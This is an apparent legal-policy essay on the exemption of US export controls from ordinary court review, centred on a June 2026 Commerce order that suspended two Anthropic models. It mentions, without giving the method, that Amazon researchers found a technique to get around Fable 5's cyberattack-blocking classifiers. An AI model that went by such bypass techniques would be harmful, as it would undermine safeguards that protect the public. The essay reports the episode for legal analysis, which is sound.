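Review by the Under Secretary stays within BIS, so it is not external review. The Under Secretary can delegate the case to a deputy or another BIS official, and no rule excludes someone who worked on the original refusal. The Under Secretary's decision is "final" and normally ends the matter, whereas final agency action can usually be challenged in court.

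One advantage of the procedure over judicial review is that the Under Secretary can read the classified file and grant the licence outright. But like any internal appeal, it offers little protection against a refusal that came from the agency's leadership.

### A temporary measure from 1949

The exemption dates from the first comprehensive export control law. According to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, Congress gave two reasons for the exemption in 1949. It regarded the law as a temporary extension of wartime measures, and it thought export controls were closely tied to foreign policy and national security.

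The controls lasted, and Congress gradually softened the exemption without repealing it. The U.S. Code's *§ 4615. Administrative procedure and judicial review*, part of the 1979 export statute, includes rights that Congress added in 1985 and 1988. An applicant could ask an administrative law judge, who hears cases inside an agency, to decide whether its product was on the control list. The judge had 90 days to rule, and the Secretary of Commerce then had 30 days to accept or reject the ruling. This appeal was still internal, but companies facing penalties, or emergency orders that cut off their export privileges, could appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

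The Export Administration Act barred courts from reviewing licence refusals under the Administrative Procedure Act. It was the only major export control statute to do so, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). Congress passed a bill in 1990 that would have allowed limited court review of licensing, but the President pocket-vetoed it.

The 1979 statute also expired repeatedly. After it last lapsed, in August 2001, the President kept the export rules in force under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which has no APA exemption. This helped companies seek court review. In *Micei International v. Department of Commerce* (2010), the department had fined Micei, a Macedonian sporting goods and military supply company, $126,000 and suspended its export privileges for five years. The D.C. Circuit held that the special right to appeal directly to it had lapsed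 with the statute, but that Micei could seek ordinary APA review in a district court.

The case concerned a penalty, and the department did not argue that any exception to APA review applied. The court did not decide whether an applicant who was refused a license could also have sued. But its reasoning suggests that exporters had better access to the courts while the statute was lapsed than they have had since Congress replaced it.

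It is hard to establish why the 2018 Act kept the exemption. The House Financial Services Committee's report describes the exemption in one sentence and gives no reason for it. The drafters most likely copied it from the 1979 text, since the 2018 text lists exactly the same APA sections and the drafters had other priorities. One was to give the export rules a permanent legal basis after years of emergency orders, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*. Officials may also have wanted to undo the effect of *Micei*, but the committee's report contains no sign of this.

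Section 4821 copies the exemption but leaves out the appeal to an administrative law judge over the control list and the appeals to the D.C. Circuit. Unlike earlier export statutes, the 2018 Act has no expiry date (Congressional Research Service, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*), so one of the two reasons given for the exemption in 1949, that the law was temporary, no longer applies.

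### Should judges see these cases?

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended repealing the exemption in 1991. It argued mainly that most export licensing resembles other licensing, in that officials apply rules to facts, companies have money at stake, and mistakes happen. Because nobody could sue, the department had little incentive to explain itself, and its refusal letters were often too brief for exporters to tell what had gone wrong or whether the next application would fare better.

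ACUS did not want to treat export controls exactly like any other licence. It proposed that:

- a single court, the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, should hear all the cases, because it already knew trade and technology;
- the department should explain refusals well enough for applicants to contest them, and publish decisions that could guide others;
- applicants or their lawyers should see as much classified evidence as security allowed, if necessary under an order not to disclose it;
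- the Secretary or a delegate should personally read any evidence still withheld during an internal appeal, and certify that it was properly classified and supported the refusal;
- a company should get a prompt formal hearing after the department suspended or revoked its licence for reasons specific to that company or product.

The hearing after a suspension would probably matter most to AI developers. ACUS accepted that officials sometimes have to act first, and would not have required a hearing when, for example, relations with a country suddenly changed. But an order against one developer's model usually rests on facts about that developer or model, which the developer is well placed to dispute.

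The government has a serious case for keeping the exemption. Many refusals rest on predictions about what a foreign buyer will do, and the evidence may come from spying on that buyer. A judge would struggle to test such a prediction, and even a short explanation could reveal that American agencies are watching the buyer. Licensing is also a tool of diplomacy. Officials might refuse a sale during a negotiation and approve an identical one three months later, which could look arbitrary to a court that expects similar cases to be treated the same way.

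A mistaken stay would be dangerous too, because any model weights Larkspur sent abroad in the meantime could not be recovered. Pinkert and Blanford, both private trade lawyers at the time, warned that court review of how the department classifies products could cause delay and uncertainty and reduce flexibility as threats change. They suggested that an administrative law judge could instead review classifications under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard, with no further appeal.

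Defenders of the exemption can also argue that Congress supervises export policy. Section 4821 requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations and to explain why. This is a reasonable check on general rules, but a committee is unlikely to find out the facts of an individual case, such as which version of Larkspur's model the testers used.

On balance, the government's arguments support deference and caution about stays more than they support a complete exemption. Judges already tend to side with the government on export controls. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, concludes that courts will generally uphold export decisions that have a rational national security basis. If so, repealing the exemption would reverse few refusals. The main benefit would probably be that officials would write better reasons for their decisions because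 a judge might read them.

If Congress repealed section 4821, the APA's own exceptions for "foreign affairs functions" would remain. ACUS saw these as a narrower safeguard that could replace the blanket exemption. But in March 2025 the State Department declared that all agency efforts to control international trade are a foreign affairs function. One trade lawyer saw this as an attempt to shield tariffs and export controls from APA review, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Notice Removing Trade From APA Review Ultimately Subject to Court Review* (2025). The courts will decide how far the declaration reaches. The APA's foreign affairs exceptions cover rulemaking and formal hearings, not court review, so the declaration alone should not keep a refused exporter out of court after repeal.

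### Appeals in China and the UK

China and the UK also give refused exporters an internal appeal. The main difference is what happens afterwards.

| | United States | China | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reconsiders a refusal | The head of BIS or a delegate | Normally the ministry that refused | Normally a senior official in the licensing unit |
| Time to appeal | 45 days | Usually 60 days | 28 days |
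| Time to decide | "Reasonable time" | Usually 60 days, with a possible extension | Target of 30 working days |
| Ordinary court review afterwards | No | No | Yes |

Article 41 of China's Export Control Law lets an applicant who is refused an export license seek "administrative reconsideration" and makes the result final, according to the official translation in China Justice Observer's *Export Control Law of China (2020)* (2020). Chinese courts do not hear challenges to decisions that a statute makes final within the administration, so the applicant cannot challenge the result in court. The time limits in the table come from China's general law on reconsideration.

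The first decision can also be slow. The commerce ministry has a published limit of 45 working days but often takes longer, and national security consultations have no fixed time limit, according to the Canadian Trade Commissioner Service's *Understanding China's Export Control Law*.

Article 41 covers only refusals, but officials have other powers under the same law that could affect an AI developer just as much. They can impose temporary controls on unlisted technology for up to two years, and can then extend them. They can also notify an exporter that an unlisted product may endanger national security, which obliges the exporter to apply for a licence. This power closely resembles an is-informed letter.

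China could bring AI models into this system through the draft export controls on 23 AI technologies that it published on 16 October 2026. The controls would apply when a company deploys a restricted model overseas, but not when foreigners use it through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

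The rights of a developer refused a licence would depend on the law behind the final list. The Export Control Law covers technologies, services and technical data, so it could easily cover AI models. Under that law, the decision on reconsideration would be final. China's older regulations on restricted technology exports instead let a company choose between reconsideration and a lawsuit. If the government used those regulations, a Chinese developer could have a clearer route to court over a refused licence than an American one, though a Chinese judge seems unlikely to rule against the ministry on a matter of national security.

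The formal rules for British appeals are much like the American ones. Article 33 of *The Export Control Order 2008* (2008) entitles an applicant to written reasons for a refusal and 28 days to appeal to the minister responsible for export licences. The refusal stands in the meantime. The Export Control Joint Unit's *ECJU service and performance code* says the licensing unit's Head of Special Casework normally considers the appeal. If that person or someone more senior made the original decision, the unit must arrange for somebody else to consider the appeal independently. BIS could adopt the same rule without any change in the law.

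Unlike section 4821, article 33 does not exclude the courts, so a British exporter that loses its appeal can seek judicial review. In the best-known licensing case, brought by campaigners who opposed exports, the Court of Appeal held in 2019 that ministers had acted unlawfully in licensing arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Ministers had not tried to establish whether earlier air strikes in Yemen had broken humanitarian law. The judges considered some of the evidence in closed session and left the licensing decision to ministers, who reconsidered it and resumed licensing the following year.

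## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to keep two of Anthropic's models off the market for 18 days. The company negotiated, a customer sued, and the department withdrew the order before any court ruled on it.

### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Fable 5 was meant for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

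At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard that quotes the letter, Anthropic needed a licence "until further notice" to send either model to any destination or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply. Under the export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's own engineers in the United States.

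Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later sued over the order. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) suggests that a total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, but Anthropic probably could not have sorted its users by nationality in one evening. The UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time, also lost access.

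Talks began almost immediately, and Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June. Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, two weeks after the first. (A note by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq wrongly says one week.) The second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

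The version with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. That sequence makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the models, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), his letter listed three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

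Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. For future models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic promised the government early access to the model and its safeguards. It also promised staff to work alongside government testers and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but much of it went well beyond fixing one flaw and resembled the testing framework that the President's executive order of 2 June had described as voluntary.

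Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers object that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and doesn't provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal. Some informal control also continued after the order ended. When Anthropic announced that the controls on Mythos 5 had been lifted, it said it was still coordinating with the government on giving the model to more Glasswing partners.

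### Two accounts of the trigger

The dispute began with researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. They found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and their findings reached the government. The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was and what happened next.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the administration's version of events, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government turned to export controls as a last resort.

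Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a much smaller problem. The company said officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor software vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could also find. The statement mentions no earlier request to fix or withdraw the model. On 30 June Anthropic added that Fable 5 had in one case written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but that every other model it tested could do the same, including some much weaker ones.

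That comparison is the best part of Anthropic's case because outsiders can check it. If an older, weaker model can do the same thing, removing Fable 5 from the market achieves little. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it covered only the examples in Amazon's report. Officials may have feared that a determined attacker could use a similar technique to unlock more of the underlying model's capabilities. Anthropic says this technique exposed no such capabilities.

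The government's own testers might have settled the point. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the department's AI testing centre. Yet Anthropic says the same centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Both statements could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a dangerous gap. A reviewer would have wanted to see what the centre told Lutnick before 12 June.

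US officials may also have issued the order because of a concern, reported by Semafor, that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, said to be a South Korean telecoms company. Export law fits that concern much better than it fits a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's first letter gave no factual basis for the order, so outsiders could not tell which concern had prompted it. Courts normally judge an agency's decision on the reasons it gave at the time, and a court reviewing this order would have had no such reasons to assess.

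Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the Commerce Department had singled out this company's models. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. This evidence about Lutnick's motives is circumstantial. He lifted the controls quickly, which suggests that he wanted concessions more than he wanted to destroy the product.

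### Is using a model remotely an export?

When someone in Toronto types a question into Fable 5, the model stays on servers elsewhere and only an answer comes back, so a court reviewing the order would first have had to decide what, if anything, Anthropic was exporting.

| Possible export | Who would need a licence to receive it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to them, or anyone abroad who gets a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
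| A dangerous answer | Foreign users who obtain controlled technical information | The letter did not identify any such information |
| Use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside its rules |

Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work on national security at the Justice Department, thought the government had at least a plausible legal framework. He considered the weights the clearest case, and thought some answers might count as "technology", because the rules define that term as information needed to develop or use controlled items. But he found it far from clear that remote use was an export. He wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter, so he had to infer its legal basis.

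Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay written after the text became public, is more doubtful. When the user is a foreign national inside the United States, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is theoretical access to it. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the code. The essay also considers the argument that each answer is itself technology. That would establish a release, since the user plainly receives the answer, but Lutnick had restricted the models, not particular answers.

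BIS's guidance supported the same conclusion. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over foreign remote access. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown take the bill as a sign that the bureau lacked that power. Courts usually give such evidence little weight, though, because Congress sometimes legislates to confirm a power that an agency already has.

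The government's best answer is probably that access allows distillation, in which someone asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If training on enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, access resembles a slow transfer of the technology.

The Harvard essay replies with a comparison to object code, the version of a program that computers run. An engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code, yet giving object code to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export. This argument is good for foreign users inside the country but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the United States can still be an export. Anthropic could still say that it was sending only answers, not source code or object code.

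Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict ordinary chatbot use at all, Gizmodo reported. If so, Anthropic could have left Fable 5 running for the public and dealt only with foreign employees who handled the weights. But it would have risked criminal penalties if that reading was wrong. A court could have settled the letter's meaning in a short ruling, but there was no easy way to ask for one.

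### The two powers Lutnick cited

Even if remote use is an export, the department still needed a power to restrict it. Lutnick cited two.

The first was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military intelligence. PocketLaw's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* reproduces the basic ban. A company may not export an item without a licence if it knows the item is intended for the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, or for those services' work. A second paragraph lets BIS impose a licence requirement by letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that specific exports will be used by or for those services.

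The government could argue that a ban limited to users in China would be easy to evade because spies hide their identities. A Chinese military unit, for example, might open an account through a company in Singapore. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for seeing a risk, but it found no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person. BIS had usually sent is-informed letters about particular buyers, for instance to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

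The licence procedure shows how poor the fit was. The Bureau of Industry and Security says an applicant under this section must provide all the information it has about the military-intelligence user or use. Anthropic would have had no such information to provide about a Canadian programmer at a legal software company.

The second power was section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which deals with emerging and foundational technologies. The text on FindLaw supports the department on one important point, because it expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required", which describes an is-informed letter. However, it allows these controls for technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)". That subsection sets up an identification process involving Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies, as CustomsMobile's *Requirements to identify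 and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* shows, and the process must include a public comment period.

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick about this on 18 June. Their letter, in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), asks whether the department followed the required process before treating the models as emerging technology and, if not, why it thought it could skip that process. It also asks for the evidence of a military-intelligence risk, the criteria for lifting the order, and the date anyone first raised the problem with Anthropic.

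Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He explained that is-informed letters do not need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that licence applications may need. This is a reasonable answer for the military-intelligence rule, which has no identification process. But it does not address section 4817, where the question is whether anyone had identified the technology before Lutnick restricted it. The department could point to a 2018 notice in which BIS asked for comments on AI, among other fields, as a possible emerging technology. However, requesting comments on a whole field does not amount to identifying Fable 5, or even models of its kind.

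This seems the strongest objection to the order, because it depends on the words of the statute and not on how much a chatbot's answers resemble a technology transfer. The government might still have won on the military-intelligence rule alone.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also have identified the technical features that worried it and published a temporary entry on the control list for any model that had them. That would have taken longer, but the same rule would have applied to Anthropic's competitors, and they would have known where the limit was.

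### What Anthropic could do in 18 days

Anthropic had four options, and the three formal ones were poor.

Lutnick's letter invited Anthropic to apply for licences, but BIS may take 90 days or more to process an application. A licence for a named hospital or bank might have been realistic. For a public chatbot with customers worldwide, Anthropic would have needed something close to a licence for the general public, which amounts to asking BIS to cancel the order.

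An internal appeal would have gone to Kessler, but Lutnick, who heads Kessler's department, had signed the order. Kessler would have had to overrule him on a matter of national security, and Lutnick could then have issued the order again.

The third option was a lawsuit. Because of the APA exemption, Anthropic could not have made the usual claim that the order was arbitrary or unexplained. It could have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his statutory powers, but courts accept that argument only in clear cases. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company made a similar argument, that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow the department to restrict exports to firms over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, in an opinion by Judge Katsas, refused to suspend the restriction because the company had not shown that the department was violating a clear and mandatory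 limit.

Under that test, uncertainty about the law helps the government. The Harvard essay calls the order's legal backing novel and uncertain, which would be a weakness under ordinary review. In a case about excess of power, however, Anthropic would have needed to show that the order was plainly forbidden. It might have met that standard by pointing to the missing identification process, but probably not with the argument about remote use.

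Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue, in talks that Semafor describes as intense and daily. It had good reasons apart from the law. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and the officials it would have sued were the ones who could restore its models that week. On 12 June Anthropic said the order did not meet the standards of a fair and transparent process, but when Legion, one of its customers, sued on 23 June, Anthropic pointed reporters to a statement thanking the administration for its partnership.

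Negotiation was almost certainly faster than a court would have been, and it produced a better classifier. Both are reasons to leave such disputes to officials and engineers. If Sacks was right about the danger, a hearing before the order would also have left a hazardous model running in the meantime. But the talks did not publicly establish whether he was right. Anthropic had to negotiate with its main product switched off, and no reviewer could say which of the government's demands the law supported.

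In his July testimony, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the route in the executive order. His remark supports critics who say that the voluntary framework rests on a threat, although he made it after GPT-5.6 had come out. Developers deciding whether to cooperate on their next model would still have good reason to take it into account.

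### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech is a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, and its platform depended on Anthropic's models. It sued in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June, in *Legion LegalTech Corp. v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225. Anthropic was not a party.

Legion was well placed to sue. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) explains that Legion's development team included Canadians working from Canada. The order itself covered them, so the government could hardly have blamed their loss of access on Anthropic's decision to shut everyone out, as it could have for Legion's American staff. Legion called the harm existential because a company that falls behind its competitors during a suspension has difficulty catching up.

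Legion LegalTech claimed that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) and the APA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The exemption would have been an obstacle to the APA claim. The IEEPA claim is more surprising because Lutnick had not relied on that statute, but Legion may have wanted to stop the government from falling back on it. IEEPA bars controls on "informational materials", such as books and films, and Legion argued that the category includes Fable 5 and its answers.

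Legion asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction to suspend it. The letter of 26 June, three days later, did not help Legion because it left Fable 5 blocked. The withdrawal on 30 June gave Legion what it needed. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped the case voluntarily. No judge had ruled on any of its claims. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that the case had never been just about Legion (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

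The withdrawal did not automatically end the lawsuit, but a federal court cannot decide a case once there is nothing left to remedy, and the government would surely have argued that this had happened. Legion could not have kept the case going by seeking damages, because the APA does not let courts award them against the government. It did have one good reply in *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), in which the government had taken a man off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on the basis of what it then knew. The Supreme Court let his lawsuit continue because the government had not shown that it would not list him again for similar conduct in future. Lutnick promised Anthropic less, since he expressly reserved the right to bring the controls back.

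Legion might therefore have persuaded a judge to keep the case open, but few small companies would keep paying lawyers to fight an order that no longer affected them, with the APA exemption still an obstacle. A plaintiff that drops its case this early can normally sue again, so Legion could return to court if Lutnick reimposed the controls, but it would have to start from the beginning with the models already switched off.

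## Exclusions from review and their constitutional limits

Legion dropped its case, so no judge decided how much of it the export exemption would have barred. Legislators can exclude review in at least five ways. Each leaves a developer with different arguments and gives officials a different way to avoid scrutiny.

### How exclusions work

Congress can exempt a whole statute from ordinary court review, as section 4821 does for export controls. A developer can then claim only that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly beyond their powers. This creates a risk that an agency with a choice of statutes will pick the exempt one. A flaw in a model's safeguards endangers Americans at least as much as foreigners, so it naturally belongs under a domestic release rule, but officials can avoid ordinary review by treating it as an export problem.

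Other exclusions protect only findings about security or foreign policy. Under the satellite rules, the Secretary of Commerce must accept such findings from Defense and State for Tier 3 systems. A developer can still dispute everything outside the finding, including whether the right official made it and whether the technical tests were sound. An agency may respond by moving the disputed fact into the finding. For example, an outsider can check a report that a model wrote attack code in 6 out of 100 trials, but a finding that the model "gives hostile states an unacceptable advantage" looks like a security judgement even if it rests on the same trials.

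Legislators sometimes exempt interim orders from review because they expect them to be short, as the FRONTIER Act would for its provisional orders. An agency could abuse this by issuing one interim order after another. The developer could then argue that the order had outlasted its legal limit, or that officials had denied it a fair process. The company ICON made a similar fair-process claim in a customs case before the U.S. Court of International Trade (2026). It sued on 13 April over interim measures that Customs had imposed during an investigation, alleging that it had received no prior notice or real chance to be heard. The court granted a temporary restraining order ten days later, and then a preliminary injunction. Judges would probably hesitate longer over an order that officials had justified on security grounds.

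A statute can also exclude review without mentioning courts. The APA does not let courts review decisions "committed to agency discretion by law", which usually means that the statute gives a judge no standard to apply. If a law lets a regulator block a model that *is* dangerous, a court can review whether the model is dangerous, but if the law covers any model that the regulator *deems* dangerous, the court may have no standard to apply. A developer would then have to find one elsewhere in the statute, such as a deadline or a list of factors that officials must consider. An agency that helps to draft its own law could ask for the word "deems", and few legislators would notice that it can limit review.

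Presidential decisions are largely outside the APA because the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not an agency. The law on foreign investment goes further. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments, examines foreign purchases of American businesses. The President can then block or undo a purchase on security grounds, and the statute bars courts from reviewing his actions and findings, though a company can still challenge the process that led to his decision. Because the President's decisions are harder to challenge, an agency with a weak case might ask him to sign the order.

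A decision is not exempt from review merely because it concerns security. In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal district court in Washington considered the company's challenge to its listing by the Pentagon as a "Chinese military company". The court compared the listing to a scarlet letter and noted that it also bars the company from Department contracts. Congress could have excluded such listings from review, but the law contains no such exclusion.

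### Constitutional claims

Courts presume that an exclusion does not cover constitutional claims. The leading case is *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The CIA dismissed a covert electronics technician in 1982 after he told a security officer that he was gay. The statute let the Director dismiss any employee whenever he "shall deem such termination necessary or advisable" in the national interest. The Supreme Court held that the technician could not use the APA to challenge the Director's judgement, because a judge could test it only by cross-examining the Director about national security.

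But the justices let the technician's constitutional claims continue. They held that Congress must say clearly if it wants to bar such claims, partly to avoid the "serious constitutional question" that would arise if no court could hear them. The government warned that a lawsuit would mean rummaging through the CIA's affairs. The Court replied that judges already heard employment discrimination claims against the agency and could control what it had to disclose.

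Two justices thought this went too far. Justice O'Connor argued that Congress could close the lower federal courts to such claims because the Director's work was so closely tied to the President's power over foreign relations. Justice Scalia did not see how a decision could be unreviewable and yet reviewable for constitutional defects. He also pointed out that even the loosely worded CIA statute would forbid the Director from dismissing someone to give a cousin the job.

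*Webster* sets a rule for reading statutes, so Congress might be able to overcome it with explicit wording. If an AI law barred "any claim, including a claim under the Constitution", a court would have to decide the question the majority avoided, which is whether Congress can deny all judicial review of a constitutional claim.

A more practical limit is that most regulatory mistakes, such as testing the wrong version of a model, are not unconstitutional. Punishing a company for criticising the President, however, may violate the First Amendment, and such claims can succeed even in foreign policy. In *L.C. v. Trump* (2026), the husband and daughter of Francesca Albanese, a human rights scholar, alleged that the government had imposed sanctions on her for her speech. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction that May. A developer would still need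 evidence of motive, and an unexplained order like the first letter to Anthropic would provide little.

### Action wholly beyond an agency's powers

A developer can also claim that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. Courts allowed such claims before the APA existed, and they still sometimes do when no statute provides for judicial review. In *Leedom v. Kyne* (1958), the labour board had put professional and non-professional employees into one bargaining unit without letting the professionals vote, which the statute expressly forbade. The Supreme Court let the employees' association challenge the decision even though the usual routes to review were unavailable.

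The Court narrowed this claim further in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had licensed a private company to store spent nuclear fuel in Texas, away from any reactor. The state and a private business argued that the Commission had no power to license such a site. The justices held 6–3 that neither could sue, because neither had become a party to the licensing proceedings.

The Supreme Court also rejected the ultra vires claim. It limited such claims to cases where an agency acts entirely outside its powers and contrary to "a specific prohibition" in a statute. Arguing that a general licensing power does not cover a particular facility is not enough. Even a clear violation may not support an ultra vires claim if the statute offers another adequate route to court or "forecloses all other forms of judicial review". The Court quoted an earlier judge who called such a claim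 a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

That last restriction matters when drafting an AI law. An exclusion from the APA alone, like the one in section 4821, seems to leave the ultra vires claim available. A clause barring every court from reviewing a decision by any means could remove that claim too, leaving only constitutional claims.

The ruling would also have weakened Anthropic's best argument against the June order, that nobody had put its models through the identification process in section 4817. The government could reply that the section sets a condition but does not prohibit anything. Anthropic could answer that a power over technology "identified pursuant to" a process does not extend to other technology. That is a good argument, but a court might treat it as an ordinary dispute about statutory authority, the kind the justices said Texas had tried to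 present as something more.

Two arguments that would help a developer in an ordinary APA case would not help much against an exclusion from review. The first is that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that, for this reason, no existing agency has the power to require approval before an AI model's release. The second is that, since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its statute. Both arguments could show that an agency stretched a vague statute, but not that it broke a specific prohibition.

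The export regulations do not cover software that is already widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's essay on the June order calls this exception a plausible way out for Anthropic. But it is doubtful that a public chatbot qualifies, since users never receive the software. Even if it did, violating the agency's own regulation might not count as violating a statutory prohibition.

Critics say *NRC v. Texas* lets agencies protect themselves from challenge. The Pacific Legal Foundation (2025), an advocacy group that filed a brief in the case, objected that the Commission could shield its claimed authority from judges. The criticism applies mostly to outsiders, because licence applicants are automatically parties while outsiders must persuade the Commission to admit them, although they can go to court if it refuses. But the part of the ruling on ultra vires claims may reach much further. Farah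 (2025) reported in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* that at least two legal experts thought it could limit challenges to illegal executive action more generally.

### Notice, evidence and a chance to answer

A company that cannot contest a security finding may still have a right to contest how officials reached it. Ralls, a company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought several companies that were developing a wind farm near a US Navy site. After CFIUS examined the purchase, the President ordered Ralls to sell them.

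In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), the D.C. Circuit accepted that it could not review the President's judgement about the danger. But it found no clear and convincing evidence that Congress had meant to bar a claim that the process was unfair. It held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Due process required officials to tell the company what they intended to do, give it the unclassified evidence, and let it reply before the President decided.

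Ralls had met CFIUS and presented its own evidence. The court called this "plainly not enough" (quoted in Squire Patton Boggs, 2014) because Ralls could not address concerns that nobody had explained to it. The government did not have to hand over classified evidence, according to Jones Day's *DC Circuit Holds That CFIUS Must Provide Due Process* (2014).

The D.C. Circuit also let Ralls keep challenging the order CFIUS had issued before the President acted, because CFIUS could issue similar orders that ended before any court could review them. An AI regulator therefore might not be able to avoid review of its own defective order by referring the case to the President.

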